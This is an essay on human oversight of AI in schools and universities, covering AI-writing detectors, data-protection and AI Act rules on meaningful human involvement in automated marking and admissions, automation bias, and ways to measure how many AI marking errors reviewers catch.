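Defenders of detectors say that a flag only gives staff a reason to look further, and many universities officially take this position. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that staff may ask for drafts and notes and discuss the work with the student. The university tells students that such a conversation is informal and not an allegation. In practice, the distinction between an inquiry and an allegation can be unclear. Farrago interviewed a student who received a formal accusation four months after submitting an essay.

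The defence works if the inquiry produces independent evidence, meaning evidence that would probably differ between a student who wrote the essay and one who did not, even if the detector gave both the same score. Suppose the university investigates all 36 flags from the class with 20 AI-written essays, where the detector correctly flagged 16 of those essays and wrongly flagged 20 others. It asks each flagged student for a version history, the word processor's record of changes to a document. If 18 of the 20 honest students can show the essay growing over several days, but only two of the 16 who used AI can, then 16 students have no such record, and 14 of them used AI. A panel that upheld only those 16 flags would be right 88% of the time, compared with 44% if it upheld all 36.

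The result depends on honest students having kept the record. If only ten of the 20 could produce one, the panel would uphold 24 flags and be wrong about ten of them. Universities should tell students what to keep before they start writing, and if a university did not, a missing history should count for little. A version history can also wrongly clear a student, since someone can retype an AI's essay slowly. Notes, abandoned arguments and marked-up sources are harder, though not impossible, to fake convincingly.

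An oral examination tests whether the student understands the work, and it should take place soon after submission. In one OIA case, an international student failed to show a good understanding of the coursework but said the long delay had affected their memory. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied too heavily on the oral. A student may explain their own essay badly because they are nervous, or explain an AI's essay well because they have studied it. Asking how the student found a source, or why they dropped an argument from an earlier draft, tests authorship better than asking for a summary of the conclusion.

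The OIA's *Casework note* says that the burden of proving misconduct is on the university, not the student. It advises universities to share the detector's report and any earlier work they use for comparison, explain what they think a file's metadata shows, and consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could explain the style. These steps give the student a chance to correct the reviewer, which is especially useful when the reviewer has no other way to find a mistake.

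A university that investigates only flagged essays will still miss the AI-written essays that the detector missed, including most of those that students ran through a humanizer. It could avoid this by asking every student for drafts or a short conversation about the essay. Ten minutes with each of 1,000 students would take about 167 hours, compared with six hours for the 36 flagged students. A compromise that would take less time is to talk to the flagged students and a random sample of the others, without telling the examiner which students were flagged. The examiner would then hear how well students without a flag explain their essays, and could judge the flagged students by the same standard.

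## When the law counts a person's involvement as meaningful

In the Adelphi case, the professor and the integrity officer each seem to have thought the other had made the decision. A similar question arises under data protection laws in Europe and California, because some of their strictest rules apply only when no person has taken a real part in a decision.

For example, a lecturer might have to review marks that software has proposed for 200 essays of 1,500 words each. The marks count toward the students' degrees. In one hour she opens every essay, changes six marks and approves the other 194. She is well qualified and free to change any mark, but she has spent an average of 18 seconds on each essay. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take six minutes, and reading them all would take 20 hours.

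### Token approval under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It covers marking, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

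An organisation could easily avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they finalised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight has to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

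The lecturer has the authority and competence to change the marks. But a regulator would probably treat most of her 194 approvals as token gestures, because she has not read those essays, which are the most relevant data. The six marks she changed may count as meaningful involvement if she read those essays properly first. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so careful work on six essays does not make up for the rest.

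The guidelines set no minimum time, and 18 seconds would be plenty for a one-line maths answer. The effect on the student also matters. A mark that counts toward a degree may well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a mark on a practice quiz almost certainly is not.

If the 194 decisions are solely automated, the university needs one of the exceptions. Consent is a weak basis because students can hardly refuse their university's way of marking. The contract exception requires automation to be necessary, and it is not obviously necessary when lecturers can mark without it. The remaining exception is a national law that authorises the decisions. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

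### A score that others draw on strongly

In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

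The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, the woman could have asked it how it had decided, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty under Article 22.

The ruling could matter for university admissions. If a testing company scores an applicant's English by machine and a university rejects almost everyone below a certain score, the company may have made the decision, even though an admissions officer signed the letter. The ruling probably matters less for the lecturer's marking software, because the university remains responsible for the decision if the supplier processes essays only on the university's instructions.

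The Court did not say how often someone has to follow a score before they draw on it strongly. The lecturer's 97% acceptance rate suggests strong reliance but doesn't establish it, because it doesn't show whether the lecturer formed a view of each essay. A colleague who marked all 200 essays before seeing the software's marks could also agree with 97% of them.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. This could let students challenge a mark without first having to work out what the software did.

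### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

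The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this phrase in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
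- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This has to happen for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. Under British rules, Massachusetts's practice of having people rescore 10% of essays would leave the other 90% solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, so the experts' choice of the 2020 exam model would not have met the ICO's requirement.

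The ICO also distinguishes between a system that evaluates someone and one that only applies a rule a person has already set. By that reasoning, software that marks a multiple-choice test from the lecturer's answer key probably makes no decision of its own, but software that evaluates an essay does. The guidance lists awarding grades among the decisions that may have a significant effect.

Our lecturer does poorly on the last of the five criteria. The ICO advises keeping a record of human involvement, and that record could make the problem obvious. A log with 200 approvals in an hour would weaken any claim by the university that she had considered each essay.

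The consequences are milder than in the EU, however. A British university can often let software decide if the university has another lawful basis for using the data and the decision doesn't use sensitive data such as health information. The university must tell students about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It might reasonably prefer meeting these requirements to falsely claiming that its lecturers read everything.

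Reviewing only contested marks would also take much less time. If ten of the 200 students contested their marks and a lecturer spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take two and a half hours. But students do not contest marks that are too high, and many will not notice one that is slightly too low. If the software had marked ten essays too high and ten too low, and half of the second group complained, 15 of the 20 errors would remain even if the lecturer handled every complaint perfectly. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that children may be less able to understand or challenge decisions, so schools have even less reason to rely on complaints.

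Organisations often misjudge whether their human involvement is meaningful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the regulator their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. A school that calls its marking tool "teacher-led" could easily make the same mistake. The ICO's guidance was still a draft this autumn, and the regulator must also write a statutory code of practice. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement through regulations, which Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for.

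### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about people. According to the National Law Review, human involvement under these regulations requires that the person know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

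According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a business that uses the output without meeting all three conditions has made the decision without human involvement. It must then notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. Human review is optional under the regulations, but businesses have a reason to provide it because real review takes the technology outside the rules.

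The lecturer would probably fail the second condition, because she did not analyse the student's essay, which is plainly relevant to its mark. But the regulations define educational decisions mainly as those about admission, credentials such as degrees, and suspension or expulsion. Her marking would count as such a decision only if it effectively decided whether someone received a credential.

Most California lecturers work for institutions that the regulations don't cover. According to Mondaq's *California's ADMT Regulations*, the regulations generally apply to for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above about $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. This excludes public and non-profit private universities. The regulations would cover a large for-profit college, so two students whose lecturers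 approve marks in the same way may have quite different rights.

### What the AI Act requires of software and schools

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including four in education, whether or not the decision is solely automated. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

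| High-risk use | Example inside the class | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning students to institutions or courses | Software that evaluates applications | A chatbot that explains entry requirements |
| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes marks counting toward a final grade | A pronunciation tool for practice |
| Assessing what level of education someone should receive | Software that recommends a beginner or advanced class | A tool that suggests courses to students from their own interests |
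| Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that watches online exams | A plagiarism check on homework |

Under the guidelines, adding a person does not make a system low-risk. The lecturer's software proposes marks that count toward degrees, so it is high-risk however carefully she checks them. A developer can claim an exemption if the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate personal aspects such as academic performance.

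Some of the boundaries of Europe's high-risk class are odd. Markly would probably stay outside the class if it only helped students improve their drafts, but would fall inside if its grades counted toward a final result. That distinction seems sensible. Excluding plagiarism checks on submitted essays because they do not monitor a live test is harder to defend. The same reasoning would exclude AI-text detectors used on coursework, although reviewers have more trouble checking a detector's score than a recording of an exam.

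Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to the system itself. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that these people can "remain aware" of it.

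Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, schools and universities must follow the developer's instructions for using a system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, and tell students that they are subject to it. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and report the problem.

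The lecturer's software could satisfy much of Article 14 by giving clear information about its errors, warning her about automation bias and making marks easy to change. The university could train her and confirm her authority in writing, and she could still approve 194 marks without reading the essays. Neither article mentions time, although a regulator might well say that a lecturer with one hour for 200 essays lacks the "necessary support". Neither article requires anyone to show that reviewers catch a certain share of errors.

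*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the law divides responsibility. The Act requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias, but the paper argues that design and working conditions also cause the bias and that focusing on developers does not address these causes adequately. The flight simulator studies partly support this criticism, since training people about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds. The Act is more exact about the human check when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. In those cases, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

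The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for education to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use or on sale by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A private college could therefore keep using an old marking tool indefinitely without complying, while a state university that counts as a public authority could do so only until 2030.

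The Commission had not adopted its final guidelines by 20 November 2026, so the examples in the table may still change. The technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. On 21 October 2026 national governments agreed on their position on the wider package, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament must wait until Parliament has agreed on its own position.

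### University places in France

French students used to apply to university through a national platform called Admission Post-Bac. Some degree courses could not select students on merit, even when they had too many applicants. For these, the software ranked applicants by where they lived, how high they had placed the course on their list and their family situation. It broke any remaining ties by drawing lots.

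In September 2017, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, published a formal notice telling the higher education ministry to stop making decisions about applicants by algorithm alone. French law already prohibited decisions with legal effects that rested solely on automated processing, and no person had intervened in the ministry's decisions. CNIL also objected that applicants received too little information about how the algorithm worked.

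The ministry replaced the platform with Parcoursup in 2018. Lotteries ended, and each course set up a committee to examine its applications and rank them where places were short. In legal terms, the committee now decides before the national software uses its rankings to send out offers.

But a committee with 3,000 applications and a few weeks can hardly discuss them all. The ministry gave committees a tool that calculated a ranking from weights they chose, and some wrote their own formulas in spreadsheets. If a committee gives maths a weight of 60% and French 40%, an applicant with 14 out of 20 in maths and 12 in French scores 13.2. An applicant with 13 in both scores 13.0 and ranks lower, perhaps by dozens of places. If the committee reads only the 300 files nearest the cutoff, it decides the other 2,700 by formula alone.

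Choosing the weights for an admissions algorithm is human input, and may be an improvement on a lottery, but it doesn't involve looking at an applicant. France's Constitutional Council addressed this in an April 2020 ruling on how much universities had to disclose. It said that a decision on an application could not rest solely on an algorithm, and that the committee had to assess the applicant's merits. It also required universities to publish their criteria after each admission round and say how far they had used algorithms.

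The change therefore gave applicants a right to a human assessment, but this does not show that each of them receives one. An applicant ranked 2,000th by a local formula may be in much the same position as under the old platform, except that the university now does the calculation.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has raised students' test results compared with what the students' earlier results would predict. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it kept secret. The district used them in decisions about dismissal, and the teachers' union sued.

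In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed part of the case to go to trial. He thought a jury could find that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and so no fair process before losing their jobs. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that using the scores at all was irrational. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

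Finding an error might not have helped. The software compared teachers with each other, so correcting one teacher's data could change everyone's score. The district had told teachers that a correction would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district. The fourth premise of the argument for a human check failed as well as the second, because a correction might never take effect.

School leaders were supposed to provide a separate human judgement by observing lessons. In a 2012 study of the Houston system, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Clarin Collins reported that some leaders had adjusted their own ratings to match the value-added scores. The evidence came largely from teachers' accounts, so it is unclear how common this was. Even a few such cases would mislead anyone who took agreement between the two ratings as confirmation.

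For example, imagine that both ratings run from 1 to 5 and count equally. If a principal gives a teacher a 4 and the software gives a 2, the average is 3. If the principal then lowers the 4 to a 2, the average falls to 2, the same result the software would have given alone, even though a person signed half of the evaluation.

European tests of meaningful involvement mainly concern the official's actions. The Houston ruling dealt with what the affected teacher could do, which is a useful addition because a teacher with a wrong score has more reason to look for the mistake than a principal with forty evaluations to finish.

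### AI marks and academic judgement in England

Ofqual does not allow exam boards to use AI as the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels. In *AI in Assessment*, Ravindran, who co-founded a company that sells AI marking, treats this as a reason to have assessors review and edit AI drafts. But a ban on AI as the sole marker does not establish how much the human marker has to do. If an examiner approved 200 of the AI's marks in an hour, the AI would formally not be the sole marker.

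Ofqual seems well aware of this. Jim Dickinson's Wonkhe article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) quotes a working paper that the regulator published in January. The paper warns of anchoring and says that people may be worse at checking marks than at marking. Having a person and a machine mark in parallel avoids anchoring, but the paper notes that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer.

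Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, so its rule does not cover our lecturer. But Dickinson argues that the lecturer's university could lose its protection from some student complaints. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the student complaints ombudsman, the OIA, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, which the OIA defines as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. For example, a student cannot get the OIA to decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58.

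In Dickinson's view, that protection assumes an expert has looked at the work and formed an opinion. The OIA can examine whether anyone did so, because that is a question of fact. In the MBA student's case, the marker's account of how they had worked satisfied the OIA. An account from the lecturer with 200 essays would be less likely to do so.

This argument is plausible but untested. A university might reply that the lecturer exercised academic judgement when she wrote the criteria, tested the software on sample essays and decided which marks looked wrong. Even if the OIA rejected that reply, it would not choose a new mark itself. It would probably recommend that someone at the university read the essay, which is easy to do for one student but would take much more staff time if the other 193 asked for the same.

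### Responsibility without control

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls a system *quasi-automation* when it is effectively automated because the person in it only rubber-stamps the result. His examples include border checks and the moderation of social media posts. He suggests looking at, among other things, how much time, information and support the person has and whether they can change the decision. The lecturer has authority over the marks but too little time to use it, so most of her approvals fit his description.

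In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system over which they had little control fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually in conditions where years of automation had left them with little practice at doing so. Public accounts then concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

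The same could happen to a lecturer. If the software fails a good essay and the student loses a job offer, the university can truthfully reply that a member of staff approved the mark. The developer can point to its instructions to check everything, even if both it and the university knew that nobody could check 200 essays in an hour.

There is evidence that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students before a flight simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation errors than students who did not expect to justify anything. A lecturer who knows she may have to defend her marks to an appeal panel will probably check the doubtful ones more carefully.

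However, a lecturer who has one hour can't do 20 hours of work by trying harder. The reply works better if responsibility falls on whoever sets the workload. The GDPR normally places responsibility on the university, and the AI Act places its duties on developers and institutions, so neither law is aimed mainly at the individual lecturer. Elish's criticism applies more to policies that universities and ministries write for their own staff. Singapore's rule that lecturers keep responsibility for the final grade is fair if they can also decide how long to spend on each script, or refuse to use the tool.

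Even a university may face little pressure to check automated decisions carefully, because the GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies, which include most European universities and schools. Where it can't, the regulator can still order a university to change its practice, but weak checking mainly harms the students who receive the wrong marks. Concerns like these led Ben Green to propose institutional oversight, which would require organisations to justify a system before they rely on a person to supervise it.

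## What makes oversight effective, and how to measure it

A university can follow all of these laws without ever finding out how many wrong marks its reviewers correct. To find out, it needs to know what an effective reviewer looks like and how to test one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Each can fail while the other three hold:

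- *Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the outcome. A teacher sees that software has put a pupil in the wrong maths set and fills in the objection form, but nobody reads the forms.
- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see what is wrong and what to do. A PE teacher covering for a colleague has plenty of time to check AI marks on Spanish essays, but doesn't read Spanish.
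- *Self-control* means being able to choose an action, keep attention on it and carry it through. An expert examiner is on her 150th script at midnight and no longer takes in what she reads.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A head of department, anxious about the school's results, corrects only the marks that are too low.

These conditions largely overlap with the first four premises of the argument for a human check, but none covers the fifth, that the reviewer's changes fix more errors than they introduce.

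The four conditions are enough if "sufficient knowledge" means enough knowledge to correct the errors, but that is true almost by definition. A school can then tell whether a teacher meets them only by measuring her results. If the school instead relies on what it can check beforehand, such as a qualification and a marking guide, a teacher can meet all four conditions and still fail to correct the errors. The trained tutors who judged praise with GPT-4's answer on the screen knew what good praise looked like and were free to disagree, but they still made more errors than GPT-4 did alone.

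Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a catch rate is low, since training a teacher will not help if nobody reads the teacher's objections. When one condition is not met, others may fail as a result. *Don't blame me* (2026) found, in an experiment with a simulated drone crash, that overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one.

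### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

A teacher who marks an essay before seeing the AI's mark has no suggested value to anchor on. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. Within each case, all the statements pointed to the same verdict. A supposed AI agreed with them in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw its assessment before making their own, and the others saw it afterwards.

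Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before deciding. But the participants were not professionals, and in the first experiment each saw only one wrong assessment. Tests in education give less support for deciding first. Student teachers who predicted grades did no better when they decided before seeing the AI's prediction. The evaluators in Ghana, who always graded first, usually kept their own grade, but probably lost some good candidates as a result. Deciding first seems to make people rely more on their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is good.

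*Parallel marking* applies this remedy to a whole set of work, with the teacher and the AI each marking every script separately. Jisc, a British organisation that supports technology in colleges and universities, ran a year-long pilot of AI marking that required human oversight. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that the 38 participating institutions found it hard to keep a human in the loop in practice, and identified parallel marking as one way to do so more reliably.

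The problem with oversight is the time it takes. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that, on Jisc's initial results, oversight might not save academics any time in the long run. When Wensleydale School in Yorkshire tried AI marking on mock exams, staff marked the papers alongside the system, which temporarily raised their workload, according to EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*. The school also paid about 45p for each extended answer, which would buy about 46 seconds of a tutor's time at the £35.29 an hour that the Eedi trial assumed.

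When a teacher has already marked every script, she can compare her marks with the AI's, and a large gap may reveal a mistake in hers. This parallel marking could save money if the AI replaced a second human marker. Otherwise it makes more sense as a temporary test, or on a random sample, than as a permanent routine.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Software can also interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Psychologists call such an interruption a *cognitive forcing function*, and examples from medicine include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

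In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

| Choice of ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
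| Same as the AI, when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right, over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Forcing produced no detectable overall gain, so it must have led people to make more mistakes when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a forcing design. On those figures, forcing would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because a study of this size can't measure a five-point loss precisely, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions.

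People tended to like a design less the more it reduced their overreliance. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. A review, *Who Does What?*, cites work suggesting that forcing may worsen automation bias. None of these tests involved teachers marking students' work. A marking tool could easily hide its mark until the teacher enters one, but a 30-second wait before each of 200 essays would add an hour and 40 minutes.

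### Explanations and training

An explanation is supposed to show the teacher reviewing a decision where the software went wrong, but how well it does this depends largely on how easily she can check it. She can check "No date given" in seconds by looking for a date, while checking "The argument lacks depth" takes about as long as marking the essay. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

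This is partly a calculation about time. A teacher acting only in her own interest would check a mark when

time to check < chance that the mark is wrong × time that a missed error would cost her.

Suppose 5% of marks are wrong and a teacher spends 20 minutes dealing with complaints for each error she misses. Checking a mark saves her at most one minute on average, so she would look for a missing date but wouldn't spend six minutes rereading the essay. The harm to the student counts in this calculation only if the teacher or the school gives it weight. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports evidence that people engage more with explanations when they have more to gain from a good decision.

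When researchers tested explanations on tutors, GPT-4's written reasons made the tutors more likely to follow its wrong answers. Longer analyses may not help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how much they relied on an AI's recommendations.

Training can be a general warning or practice at spotting particular errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in a medical setting. Emphasising the AI's risk of error worked better than emphasising its accuracy, although "90% right" and "10% wrong" describe the same system. A school could tell teachers how many marks in a typical class are likely to be wrong.

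Practice on real errors is more likely than a general warning to help teachers tell wrong marks from right ones. For example, if a department finds that its tool often misses labels on diagrams, teachers can learn to check those labels first. The department would have to repeat the exercise when the supplier updates the software. EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the team behind the Greek experiment is exploring whether simple, low-cost interventions can change how educators use AI, so good evidence on teachers may still come.

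### Fewer scripts or more readers

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the things that make oversight less effective. But there seems to be no experiment that varies how many AI marks teachers have to check and counts the errors they catch. A school that wants to limit how many marks each teacher checks must therefore start from how long the checking takes.

Suppose marking a 1,500-word essay takes 12 minutes, half of it spent reading. A lecturer who reads the whole essay and then spends two minutes checking an AI's draft mark and comments would need eight minutes. Marking 200 essays would then take about 27 hours instead of 40, a third less. The software could enforce this pace by releasing no more than seven drafts an hour. Reading at a reasonable pace can still be dull, so *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers stimulating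 work and some autonomy.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, describes how two days of school trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. He built a tool that could grade work and return it to students without his review. A student then thanked him for an encouraging comment that he had never seen. The comment was accurate, but he removed the automatic return feature in April 2026 and now reviews every grade before a student receives it. At one minute each, reviewing 450 assignments would still take seven and a half hours.

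A second reader might help, but two readers can also wrongly change more right marks than one reader would. Suppose each reader independently corrects 60% of wrong marks and wrongly changes 2% of right ones. The result depends on whether either reader can change a mark alone or both must agree.

| Software's error rate | Error rate after one reader | After two, if either can change a mark | After two, if both must agree |
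|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

The school should let either reader change a mark if errors are common, and require both to agree if errors are rare. Real readers are unlikely to be fully independent, and pairs did no better than individuals in the flight simulator experiment. None of these experiments involved teachers. A second reader also roughly doubles the cost of review.

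### Planting known errors

To measure a catch rate, a school can put wrong marks among the real ones and count how many its reviewers correct:

1. Two experienced markers independently mark a set of scripts without seeing the AI's marks. The school keeps the scripts on which they agree.
2. Someone who will not review the scripts gives 50 of them a wrong AI mark, modelled on errors the tool really makes. Another 200 keep a mark that the two markers gave.
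3. Reviewers receive these scripts mixed in with their ordinary work, at their ordinary pace.
4. The school compares the reviewers' final marks with the agreed ones.

If reviewers correct 30 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Both intervals hold only if the catches are independent. If ten teachers review five planted errors each and some teachers are much more careful than others, the true uncertainty is larger. Five errors are also too few to estimate any one teacher's catch rate with much precision.

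The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Suppose half the planted errors are large and half are small, and reviewers catch 22 of the 25 large ones but only eight of the 25 small ones. The overall rate is still 60%. But if four-fifths of the tool's real errors are small, reviewers will catch only about 43% of all its real errors. A school should therefore report separate rates for different kinds of error.

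Measuring oversight also requires deciding what counts as catching an error. Researchers often measure *overreliance*, which *From Text to Trust* defines as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people agree with. By that definition, a teacher who changes the AI's mark from 5 to 6 has not overrelied on it, even if the essay deserved an 8. In Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, people avoided the AI's wrong answer 52% of the time but found the right one only 27% of the time. Schools should therefore record how far the final mark is from the agreed one.

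The right marks are needed to estimate the false override rate. If reviewers change four of the 200, the estimate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 5%. If they also catch 60% of wrong marks, review would reduce errors only if the software's error rate were above a break-even point between 1.3% and 7.7%. That range is too wide to determine whether a fairly accurate tool needs review, so a school with such a tool should include many more right marks.

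Planting errors can make reviewers more alert. If 50 of 250 scripts have wrong marks, teachers will soon become suspicious. Spreading the 50 over a term in which reviewers handle 5,000 scripts adds only one error per hundred scripts. The school should tell staff that it plants errors, without saying where, even though the warning may raise the catch rate a little. If the school keeps planting errors every term, that extra care becomes part of normal review.

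Using the results to discipline individual teachers would be a mistake, because they might start changing marks defensively. Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring a report after every override may have the opposite effect, with people leaving wrong outputs uncorrected. A school that wants written reasons could ask for them on a random selection of marks, both changed and unchanged.

### Keeping planted errors away from students

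The safest material for planting errors is old work, with names removed, from students who have already received their final marks, because the errors can't affect those marks. This works well for exam boards and universities that mark anonymously, but less well for a class teacher, who knows her students' writing and would wonder whose work it was.

If the test must use current work, the school can run it after the real marking. Times Higher Education describes a proposed pilot in which educators mark as usual, students choose whether to take part, and the AI's feedback can't affect grades they have already received. Other teachers could review copies of that work with planted errors, but they might be less careful because they would know their decisions had no consequences.

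Planting errors in live marking gives the most realistic result and carries the most risk. The software should keep the original draft, label the planted one internally and block any labelled draft from going to a student. Once the teacher has finished, it should show her the planted error and give her the original to review. Someone other than the reviewer should hold a list of all 50 planted errors and confirm that each has been removed before any marks in the batch go out. The school should test the whole process on invented student accounts first.

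Some outputs are unsuitable for planted errors even with these precautions. A tutoring message reaches the student as soon as the tutor approves it, so the school has no time to withdraw a planted falsehood. A false cheating flag could damage a lecturer's opinion of a real student even if the lecturer later learned it was a test. The school should use invented students in tests of both.

### Students as a further check

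Students have read their own work more closely than anyone and have a strong reason to notice a mark that is too low. They are better able to question an AI's mark if they know that an AI produced it. Swanson recommends telling them that AI drafts comments and grades and that the teacher reviews them, because "AI may be used" explains very little. The Jisc participants also found that honest discussion helped win students over, and they jointly produced a pack for explaining AI marking to students.

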